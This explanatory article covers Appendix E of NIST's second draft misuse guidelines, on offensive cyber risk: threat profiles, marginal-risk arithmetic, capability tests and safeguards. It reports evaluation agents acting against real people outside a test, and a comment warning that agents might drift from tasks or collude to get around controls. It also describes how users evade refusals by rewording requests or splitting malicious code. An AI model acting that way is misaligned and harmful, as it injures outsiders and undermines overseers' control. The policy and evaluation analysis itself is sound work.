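# Offensive Cyber Misuse in the Second Draft of NIST AI 800-1

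## What the second draft is and why it covers cyber attacks

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines on how AI developers can keep people from deliberately using powerful AI models to cause serious harm. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Its US AI Safety Institute, a unit set up to test and study advanced AI models, wrote the guidelines. The institute issued an initial draft in July 2024 and a much longer second draft, numbered NIST AI 800-1 2pd, in January 2025. Appendix E, which is new in the second draft, applies the guidelines to offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into computer systems to steal, to spy or to disable the systems.

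The guidelines in the second draft are voluntary. Its opening sentence calls them "voluntary guidelines", whereas the initial draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), opened with only "guidelines". NIST lets each organisation meet the objectives in whatever way it thinks appropriate and proportionate to the risks of its own models, and warns that following the practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

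### Legal origins

The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under the order's definition, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

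Biden's three examples of such tasks were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and the evasion of human control. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the system's owner did not intend, and exploiting it means using the flaw to get in or do damage.

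Safeguards don't affect whether a model counts as a dual-use foundation model, so one trained to refuse hacking requests still qualifies if it has the underlying skill. Size does matter, and NIST leaves smaller, specialised models to other guidance, though it acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse them too. A small model built only to write attack code could therefore fall outside the guidelines, however well it worked.

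Biden called for the guidelines in Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the same order, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to help developers carry out red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for flaws, and to produce guidance on assessing and managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register's notice of the second draft, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), includes that section number in its title. The order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. NIST had also cited statutes, including the National AI Initiative Act, so the order was never the draft's only basis.

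A year after the order, Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made the institute the government's main point of contact for companies willing to let it test their most capable models, and put cybersecurity first in the list of risks to assess. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before release, including tests of whether they could aid offensive cyber operations. Section 3.3(e) of the memorandum also required the institute to write guidance. *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the think tank R Street, lists advice to developers of dual-use models among the institute's expanded duties, along with benchmarks for measuring what models can do. The institute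 had some testing experience of its own to draw on, and the second draft cites its pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from late 2024.

These instructions required the guidelines to cover cyber attacks, but NIST has its own reason for treating them at length, which is scale. Many of the harms a model might assist still depend on physical work, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and delivering a weapon, whereas most steps of a cyber operation happen on computers. Once a model can carry out one of these steps, an attacker can repeat it many times without being slowed by a human operator. NIST is concerned that this could change the economics of attack and defence and overwhelm defenders.

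Appendix E is also broader than the wording of Biden's order, which gave the example of automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The appendix covers any use of a model to assist with or automate malicious cyber activity, including routine tasks such as gathering public information about a target, tailoring malware to it, or writing phishing emails, which trick readers into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

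### Scope and audience

The guidelines deal with deliberate misuse and leave out accidents. They cover a criminal who orders an AI agent to knock a hospital's network offline, but not a coding agent that does so by mistake. This limit fits poorly with the order's definition, under which a model can qualify as dual-use because it is able to evade human control. The guidelines cover that ability only where a person sets out to misuse it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, responded to the initial draft with *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which pointed to the need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The second draft keeps the limit but loosens it in one place, the appendix on chemical and biological misuse,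 where NIST suggests that organisations may also look at unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. Appendix E, on cyber misuse, makes no such suggestion.

The second draft is mainly for initial developers, the organisations that first build a model. NIST reasons that they know most about a model's design and abilities, can reduce risks early enough to affect every later product, and control how the model first reaches other people. Appendix E is also for deployers, who put models into service, and for outside evaluators who work with developers or deployers.

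### The basic concepts

NIST's glossary defines *misuse risk* as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. The agency takes its notion of risk from its earlier AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling the risks of AI, and so combines the probability of a harm with its size. A model can carry a high misuse risk because it slightly improves thousands of phishing emails, which is almost certain to cause some harm, or because it gives one group a slim chance of shutting down a power grid, which is unlikely but would cause enormous harm. The risk depends on the attackers' motives and resources and the defences they meet, as well as on the model's skill.

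*Marginal risk is* the part of that risk that the model adds. A model that can check websites for a well-known flaw adds little, even if the flaw is dangerous, because free scanning software already does this. If the model could find unknown flaws in an up-to-date firewall, which few attackers can do today, it would add a great deal. NIST counts existing AI models, as well as ordinary software, among the tools attackers already have. The baseline therefore rises with each release, and a skill that adds a lot of risk in the first model to have it may add little in the next.

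*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than without it. An evaluator might give two groups of novices the same capture-the-flag exercise, in which they must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string of text, and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference in how many succeed or how fast they do. The marginal risk can be small even when the uplift is large, because attackers may already have another model that helps them just as much, or some other step of the attack may hold them up.

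A *threat profile* describes one way in which misuse could happen. NIST gives it four parts: the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. For example, a profile might describe a gang that wants to lock a hospital's files for ransom and uses a model to adapt its malware to the hospital's systems. The attack would delay treatment by cutting doctors off from patient records. One capability can belong to several profiles. NIST's own example is automated vulnerability discovery, which a criminal organisation and a nation state would use in different ways.

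A *proxy model* is an already deployed model similar enough to a planned one to help predict its risks. A developer about to train a new coding model could check whether criminals have written malware with a comparable model on the market, how much it helped them, and how well its safeguards worked.

NIST's glossary defines misuse risk, threat profile and proxy models but not marginal risk or uplift, so readers have to infer the meanings of those two terms from context. NIST defines marginal risk in passing in the section on scope, as the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". It returns to the idea in Practice 1.3, which asks developers to judge a model against the alternatives available to attackers. Appendix E uses the term in the method for estimating rare, high-impact attacks and in the advice on comparing a new model with existing models or human experts.

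Uplift first appears in Appendix C, a table of ways to measure misuse risk, in an example about novices who get a model's help with a laboratory procedure. Further down the table, an "uplift study" is a test of a human and an AI system working together. In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST describes such studies as comparisons of people with and without a model's assistance. The cyber appendix uses the word in two ways. In the main text, a "human uplift setting" is one in which the model aids a human operator rather than acting largely on its own. In a footnote, uplift is what AI provides beyond the software tools that attackers already use. The missing entry matters because the two appendices imply different baselines. A novice may do much better with a model than unaided, but no better than with a free hacking toolkit. If an evaluator reports "uplift" without naming the comparison,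 readers can't tell whether the model improved on existing tools or only on working unaided.

### The seven objectives

NIST organises the guidelines under seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk; plan to manage it; protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary; measure the misuse risk of deployments; mitigate that risk before deployment; monitor and respond to misuse; and disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk. Each objective comes with suggested practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documents that would show whether a developer had followed them.

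Under the first objective, for instance, a developer forecasts a model's abilities from proxy models, draws up threat profiles, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for each profile. NIST wants this work to start before training, when nobody knows for certain whether the model will be capable enough to count as dual-use, so a developer has to predict whether the guidelines will apply. NIST acknowledges that the state of the science may prevent developers from fully achieving some objectives, and it expects them to repeat the process as evidence comes in. Appendix E adds detail on identifying cyber risk (the first objective), measuring cyber capabilities (the fourth), and planning and applying safeguards (the second and fifth).

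### From the initial draft to the second

NIST announced the initial draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's bulletin *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The AI Alliance, which also responded, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

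In the initial draft, NIST mentioned offensive cyber operations as an example of misuse but gave no method specific to them. That draft's two appendices were a glossary and a list of safeguards. The second draft adds three more: a table of measurement methods, an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, and one on cyber misuse. NIST presented the two misuse appendices as a way to make the guidelines workable in areas of high priority for public safety and national security.

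The announcement also lists a stronger emphasis on marginal risk, which is partly a change in wording. In the initial draft, NIST already asked developers to compare a model's help with that of "alternative resources" such as other models and digital tools, but did not call the difference marginal risk. In the second draft, NIST named the idea and moved it into the statement of scope, so the whole document now applies only to added risk. NIST had also used proxy models mainly for comparison when testing a finished model, but now introduces them at the first step, together with evidence of how people have misused them in the real world.

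The first draft offered companies other than the original developer little beyond encouragement to share information and collaborate. NIST gave them their own section in the second draft, with separate advice for eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores, government agencies and the public. Cloud providers, for example, can help protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from intruders, and platforms that host models can forbid misuse in their terms of service. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, NIST added advice on learning of misuse after release and on working with hosting platforms against versions altered to make misuse easier. Both drafts warn that a developer can do very little to take back an open-weight model once it is released.

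NIST's announcement leaves out some changes, which mostly soften the text. In July 2024 NIST asked each developer to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable and to define a threshold for every threat profile. In the January 2025 draft, NIST instead asks developers to match expected capabilities with suitable safeguards, with an organisation's risk tolerance as one consideration among several. NIST first advised developers who could not manage the risk of a release to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it, but the second draft omits cancelling. NIST also changed "model theft" to "unauthorized access" and added "if necessary" to the objective about it, which suits developers who give their models away and so have no weights to guard. For cyber misuse, the most important of these changes is the removal of thresholds. Appendix E gives developers a way to estimate how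 much a model adds to cybercrime, but NIST does not ask them in the second draft to say beforehand how large an addition would be too much.

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. The Federal Register published the request for comments the same day, with a deadline of 15 March.

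## How the draft estimates and tests for added cyber risk

### Attackers, scenarios and bottlenecks

In Appendix E, NIST first suggests that developers sort attackers into groups that work in similar ways. They can't predict what each hacker will do with a model, but hackers differ too much to treat them all alike. NIST borrows two criteria, motivation and sophistication, from network defenders. States may want to spy or sabotage, while criminals may want a ransom or a company's trade secrets. Some groups have custom tools and zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, while others rely on off-the-shelf tools. The attackers also include sellers of exploits and stolen access, "hacktivists" with a political cause, and individuals who just want to do damage.

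An attacker's technical sophistication may be a worse guide to danger than it used to be. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts and mapped attackers' use of AI onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They concluded that the patterns challenge the assumption that an attacker's sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk they pose. One plausible reason is that the model now supplies some of the skill. NIST allows for this by asking developers to revise their groups as evidence of real misuse comes in.

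The developer then chooses scenarios that link a capability to a serious outcome, such as disruption of critical infrastructure or large-scale theft of intellectual property. NIST expects many of these scenarios to involve existing kinds of attack, carried out on a much larger scale or more effectively. Past attacks and war games can suggest others. Several of the most costly cyber attacks in history were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, so a developer might well include one.

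Next the developer breaks the operation into steps and looks for the ones that hold attackers up. A model that removes one of these bottlenecks may add a lot of risk, and it may also change who is worth attacking. Some victims have too little to steal to be worth a skilled criminal's time, but they could become profitable targets if an AI agent did the work cheaply. NIST asks developers to consider agents that can carry out a whole chain of steps, as well as models that help with one.

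The agency also wants developers to be specific about the task, the performance the model would need, and the defences it would meet. "Finding vulnerabilities", for example, is too vague because some are much easier to find than others. SQL injection, a common website flaw that lets an outsider slip commands into a database, is much easier to find than a flaw in a hardened operating system. The performance an attacker needs depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Someone who tests an exploit on their own copy of a program can keep trying, and a model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. Against a closely watched target, the first failure may raise the alarm, so a 5% success rate is of little use.

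### Estimating the increase in everyday attacks

NIST thinks the usual method of multiplying impact by likelihood is impractical for widespread activity such as ordinary cybercrime, because nobody can model the likelihood of every attack. It suggests starting with a baseline, the harm that a category of attack already causes, and estimating how much an AI model would increase that harm.

Published figures on attacks and their costs can supply a baseline, but the harm goes beyond direct losses to include revenue lost while systems are down, lost customer trust, and spending on defences. For harms that are hard to price, such as damage to national security, NIST suggests using what governments and companies pay to prevent them, or a measure other than money. If the data are poor, developers can combine the estimates of independent experts. Commenters later disagreed about which existing tools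 and models the baseline should include.

A model can increase the harm by three routes:

- *Automation* lets each attacker make more attacks with the same resources, for example by gathering information about targets or adapting malware to each one.
- *Attainment* makes each attack more likely to succeed. Emails tailored to the recipient may work better than generic phishing, for instance, but they take longer to write by hand.
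- *Accessibility* increases the number of attackers. A model that could reliably coach a beginner through every stage of an attack would do this.

NIST gives no equation, but its three routes match the first three terms of this one:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per successful attack

In the agency's worked example, a model takes over a task that uses 20% of the average attacker's time. An attack that took 100 hours now takes 80, so in 400 hours the attacker can make five attempts instead of four. In general, automating a share *f* of the work multiplies the number of attempts by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.25 when *f* is 0.2. The new harm is 1.25 times the baseline, so the added risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

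NIST says this calculation assumes perfect efficiency. If the attacker had to spend five of the 20 saved hours checking the model's work, the attack would take 85 hours and the multiplier would fall to about 1.18. When a model does most of the work, a small error in the human's remaining share can double the estimate. Automating 90% of an operation multiplies attempts by 10, while automating 95% multiplies them by 20.

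The same method can combine all three routes, although NIST doesn't work through such a case and the figures here are invented. Automation again multiplies attempts by 1.25. Attainment raises the success rate from 4% to 5%, another factor of 1.25, and accessibility brings in 10% more attackers, a factor of 1.1. The combined factor is 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.1, or about 1.72. A baseline of $100 million a year would rise to about $172 million, an added risk of about $72 million. Separately, the three effects would add only $60 million. The other $12 million comes from their combination, since the new attackers also make more attempts and succeed more often.

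This multiplication works only if the three effects are independent and the average successful attack does as much damage as before. The newcomers would probably be less skilled than existing attackers. If they succeeded on only 2% of their attempts, the added risk in the illustration would fall to $62.5 million.

NIST says the real effect of automation may be smaller than the simple sum if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, because additional attempts would then bring in less. The effect may be larger if cheaper attacks also increase the number of attackers. The agency asks developers to correct for such effects or use a model that includes them, and acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a best method.

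Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a more elaborate version of this arithmetic to nine kinds of attack, using the same four terms as the equation above. For each, they estimated the harm without AI and then with models that reached given scores on two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. They repeatedly drew random values from these estimates to get a range for the yearly damage. In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of the time increased the expected harm. All four terms contributed to the increases across the scenarios, which supports separating the routes as NIST does. However, a developer who counts only NIST's three routes could miss an increase in the damage each attack does.

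The inputs are the weak point. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates on one of the scenarios, and used language models simulating experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about success rates. Their estimates also spread further apart as the test tasks got harder, so they were least certain about the most capable models. The language models often gave lower estimates than the humans. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

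### Estimating rare, high-impact attacks

For infrequent disasters, NIST returns to the traditional formula. The added risk is the impact of the attack multiplied by how much the model increases its likelihood. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack on a power grid would cost $50 billion and that a model raises its annual probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The added risk is $50 billion × 0.002, or $100 million a year.

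That is more than the added cybercrime in the earlier illustration, but it depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can observe. If the experts had put the second one at 0.2%, the estimate would be half as large. NIST suggests combining several independent expert estimates or drawing on past attacks. But past attacks may be a poor guide. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects partly because attackers couldn't assemble enough experts, and he expects AI agents to ease that shortage.

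### What the tests can show

To estimate any of these increases, a developer needs evidence of what the model can do. One way to get it is to measure it directly, by having the model work on real or realistic systems isolated from the outside world. Evaluators might give it software with known or planted flaws, or put it in a cyber range (a simulated network) to see whether it can move from machine to machine and evade common defences. They can score many of these tests automatically. Tests of social engineering, the manipulation of people, are less mature because they need human subjects.

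The other way is to compare the model with existing models or human experts. Evaluators often do this with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from student or professional competitions. NIST warns that these involve smaller and simpler programs than real attacks, and that their designers meant them to be solvable and fun. A model that solves 80% of these challenges won't necessarily find 80% of the flaws in a bank's software.

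CTF scores are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. If a new model scores lower than publicly available models, it is unlikely to be much better than they are at finding real flaws. If it fails challenges that take an expert an hour, it will probably fail real tasks that take an expert a week. These inferences still depend on how closely the challenges resemble real attacks, which NIST asks developers to check with several independent experts. A high score is a reason to run more realistic and more expensive tests.

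Comparisons between models also help developers judge marginal risk. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is separate from the US institute that wrote the draft, found that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months in its cyber tests.

Evaluators must also decide whether to run an autonomous test, in which the model attempts the task alone, or an uplift study with human participants. NIST says that many tasks cannot be cleanly divided between the human and the model, so for those tasks only testing the two together gives a directly meaningful result. Such tests are hard to compare because evaluators still lack good ways to separate the operator's skill from the model's contribution. NIST returned to uplift evaluation in a separate draft in November 2026.

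### Choosing and running the tests

NIST wants the tests to cover the range of real tasks that cause concern. A model's skill at finding errors in how a program manages memory, for example, is weak evidence about whether it can find design flaws in a login system.

The draft also calls for depth, meaning enough difficult tasks to tell strong models apart. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, so the tasks could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. The expert completion times are also rough, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

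Models also often do better with more computing, either because they can reason for longer or because evaluators can run them many times and keep the best attempt. NIST suggests recording or controlling the cost, to match what an attacker might pay or to compare models fairly. Those aims can conflict, because an attacker with a valuable target has no reason to stop at a limit chosen for comparing models. The AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare them over time. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks.

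Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, matters for the same reason. NIST suggests trying prompts and supporting software on a separate set of practice tasks, then using the best combination in the test. Agents should have tools like those a human expert would use, such as a debugger or web browser. Because users will keep improving their methods after release, developers should also estimate how much better the model might get.

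Realistic tools can make a test dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had internet access, as an attacker would. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and set up real-time monitoring.

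Many challenges have published solutions, which can also inflate a model's score if the model saw them in training or looks them up online during the test. NIST calls this contamination and recommends private tasks that developers keep out of the training data.

### How the methods fared in 2026

A large trial from the research institute RAND shows how quickly an uplift result can go out of date. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A randomly chosen half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges included three complete attack chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

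On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. This matters for accessibility because beginners who give up at the first step don't go on to carry out attacks. Safeguards also limited the help participants got, as the models refused requests from half of those with AI.

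A developer couldn't use the 18-point difference directly in NIST's calculation, which requires ratios. A rise from 10% to 28% would nearly triple the success rate, whereas a rise from 60% to 78% would increase it by less than a third. The trial's speed figures are closer to what the method requires. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The speed figures also leave out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished.

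Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process stalled.

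Anyone who relied on the first study to judge the risk from beginners would have badly underestimated it within months. The second study can't separate the effect of newer models from that of using an agent instead of a chatbot, because both changed at once. In one case, a model also had an easier task because it used progress that a different model had already made on the target. Despite these limitations, the first study is still a poor guide to current risk, since an attacker can use a newer model and an agent together.

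Other evidence suggests the opposite about who benefits. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports data from a three-day CTF competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box didn't randomly assign teams to use AI, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways, which makes this weaker evidence than RAND's trial.

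Simulated networks are a better test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level CTF tasks but finished The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human about 20 hours. The difference supports NIST's warning about inferring real-world ability from CTF scores. However, the AI Security Institute soon found that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed a second cyber range that the earlier version had failed to complete.

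Those networks had weak defences. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a price at which an attacker could afford to try many networks.

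The result means an evaluator can no longer assume the best models will fail at a complete attack on a reasonably secure network. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the test network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would get into a defended company.

NIST advises developers to compare test results with what people do with similar models after release. So far, the evidence from actual use is less dramatic than the test results. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and show little sign of greater sophistication. Her observations date from November 2026 and cover only attackers that defenders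 have noticed, and the most skilled attackers are the hardest to notice. Those she describes may also be using weaker models than the ones in the institute's tests, or using them badly.

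## Safeguards and the disputes in the public comments

### Telling attackers from defenders

After estimating how much a model would add to cyber attacks, a developer has to choose safeguards. The usual ones are training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering what users ask. In Appendix E, NIST doubts that these are enough for cyber misuse, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Someone who wants a phishing email can say it is for a mailing campaign. Someone looking for a way into a program can paste in its code and pose as the programmer who wants to fix it. An attacker can also request several harmless pieces of code separately and combine them into something malicious.

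A filter strict enough to stop all of this would also block legitimate security work. Participants in RAND's trial met refusals even though they were only solving exercises. Refusals are also easy to get around. NIST notes that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply if the user rewords the request or adds extra text. The agency still considers refusing openly malicious requests useful, but only alongside other measures.

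One safeguard is to look at accounts instead of single messages. Developers can do this if they offer a model through an API, an interface that lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's servers. Developers can learn little about a user from a request to scan one server, but an account that scans hundreds of unrelated companies' servers is more suspicious. But NIST warns that security researchers can look much like attackers.

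Developers can also stage a release, for example by giving a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities first to verified organisations and software makers, so that they can fix some flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. NIST is cautious about how much this achieves. Defenders take time to adopt new tools, many organisations are slow to install patches, and many old systems, such as hospital scanners that run on unsupported software, can no longer receive them.

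Some safeguards don't depend on guessing the user's intent. NIST's example is a visible watermark on an AI-generated video of a real person, which makes the video less useful for fooling the person's colleagues but does little harm to most honest uses.

Hackers may also be able to steal the model itself, which would let them bypass the accounts, vetting and filters. NIST therefore asks developers to check their security against the attackers in their threat profiles, possibly including nation states. It suggests limiting which employees can access the weights, requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, and guarding against the transfer of very large files. NIST says a developer that relies on secrecy to keep a model safe should build the model only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should change or halt the work if that risk rises.

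To test these safeguards, NIST recommends red teams that know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. Real attackers may have more time and money, so developers can compensate by giving testers extra access or breaking their task into easier parts. After release, developers should follow hacker forums, news reports and security advisories for signs of misuse and update their detection tools to match. NIST expects attackers to adapt until existing controls stop working.

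Two organisations that commented on the second draft wanted more evidence that safeguards work. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, suggested that uplift studies include additional groups using versions of the model with different levels of safeguards. They wrote for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and mainly about biology, but their proposal would suit cyber misuse too. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the difference in performance between a group with the protected model and a group with an unprotected one would show how much help the safeguards take away.

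The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed a new practice, 6.6, for checking how well developers detect and respond to misuse. Developers would study the cases they caught, the cases they initially missed and the reasons safeguards failed, then share the lessons. NIST already suggests testing detection systems periodically, so the main addition is learning from real failures. The institute also wanted NIST to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, since agents might drift from their assigned task or work together to get around controls. This would extend the guidelines beyond deliberate misuse by people.

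Monitoring reduces users' privacy, which was one of the main concerns of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, CDT called the second draft a "marked improvement" but opposed indiscriminate access to users' conversations. It recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information. NIST had moved partway towards this by suggesting that people look only at what automated systems flag. Aggregated data could reveal a new kind of attack, but a developer would still have to identify the account to block the attacker.

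The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to extend incident reporting beyond confirmed misuse to security incidents. This matters most when model weights are stolen, because the thief might not use the model in an attack until months later.

### Existing tools or the latest models?

NIST limited the second draft to marginal risk largely because commenters had asked for it. In September 2024, the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, urged the agency to adopt the marginal-risk standard for the initial draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* (2024) did the same. Both cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. NTIA was concerned that open-weight models might face stricter limits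 than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) from SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, also endorsed NTIA's approach.

These groups got the standard they wanted but did not all describe the same comparison. The Chamber wanted to set the bar at "human legacy systems", which suggests comparing AI with how people did things before. It wanted to stop regulators from holding AI to a higher standard than other technology. But for cyber misuse, this comparison could be stricter than NIST's, which counts existing models among the alternatives. A model that hacks much faster than any person adds a lot to what people could do unaided, even if three rival models are just as fast.

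*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper's review found that AI developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. The paper also warns that, under a shift to post-AI baselines, each model may look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

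Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the yearly harm from some kind of attack by 10% over the level just before its release. No developer sees an increase of more than 10%, but harm that began at $100 million a year has reached about $259 million.

The AI Security Institute's tests on its better-defended network show how much the choice of baseline can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in equally reliably, while GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. On that network, GPT-6.2 Astra therefore adds nothing if the baseline includes GPT-6 Astra, but it adds the ability to carry out the whole attack if the baseline stops at GPT-5.6 Sol.

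A post-AI baseline, which includes recent models, is sensible for a developer deciding about a single release. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, withholding another protects nobody and denies everyone else its benefits. But every developer can reason the same way, and NIST makes none of them responsible for the total risk.

NIST asks developers to consider alternatives "already available to threat actors", but some alternatives are more available than others. A hosted model that blocks suspicious accounts is less available to a criminal than one that anyone can download. A developer that treats the two as equal will underestimate how much its own open-weight release adds to the risk.

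As a partial check, NIST suggests comparing past risk assessments with what similar models later did in the real world. This could reveal a steady rise in harm, but only after the harm had happened. The Center for AI Policy asked that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. That could help earlier if the limit applied to total harm, but a limit on the increase over the latest model would allow all ten of the 10% steps. Neither CDT nor the Institute for Security and Technology addressed the choice of baseline in their letters on the second draft.

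### Are the practices ready to use?

Industry groups complained that the initial draft asked developers to do things that nobody yet knew how to do. The AI Alliance objected that developers were expected to apply safety protocols that "do not yet exist", and wanted NIST to recommend research into them instead. It also pointed out that NIST had asked for threat profiles without explaining how to write them or which to prioritize. SIIA wanted NIST to provide technical guidance for every practice and to label any practice without it "aspirational".

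SIIA cared about the label, even though the document is voluntary, because lawmakers had begun to build NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado had in its AI act. An optional practice could therefore become a legal duty before anyone had worked out how to carry it out. SIIA also feared that people would take "managing" a risk to mean reducing it to zero.

The second draft addresses part of this complaint. Appendix E explains how developers can group attackers, choose scenarios and estimate added harm, which covers much of what the AI Alliance had found missing on threat profiles. But NIST did not adopt SIIA's label, and it describes its methods for assessing cyber risk and detecting misuse as "nascent". Developers still have little assurance that two competent teams following the appendix would reach similar answers.

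A comment from Stanford University had a more direct effect on the text. In the initial draft, NIST asked developers to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) called this too vague, and noted that in May 2024 only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. It proposed listing the details to report, such as data collection, prompts and the settings used to run the model, and NIST put almost the same list into the second draft. The Stanford researchers also wanted developers to release test code and data where possible, but NIST asks developers only to document a representative part of the data and lets them decide how much to make public.

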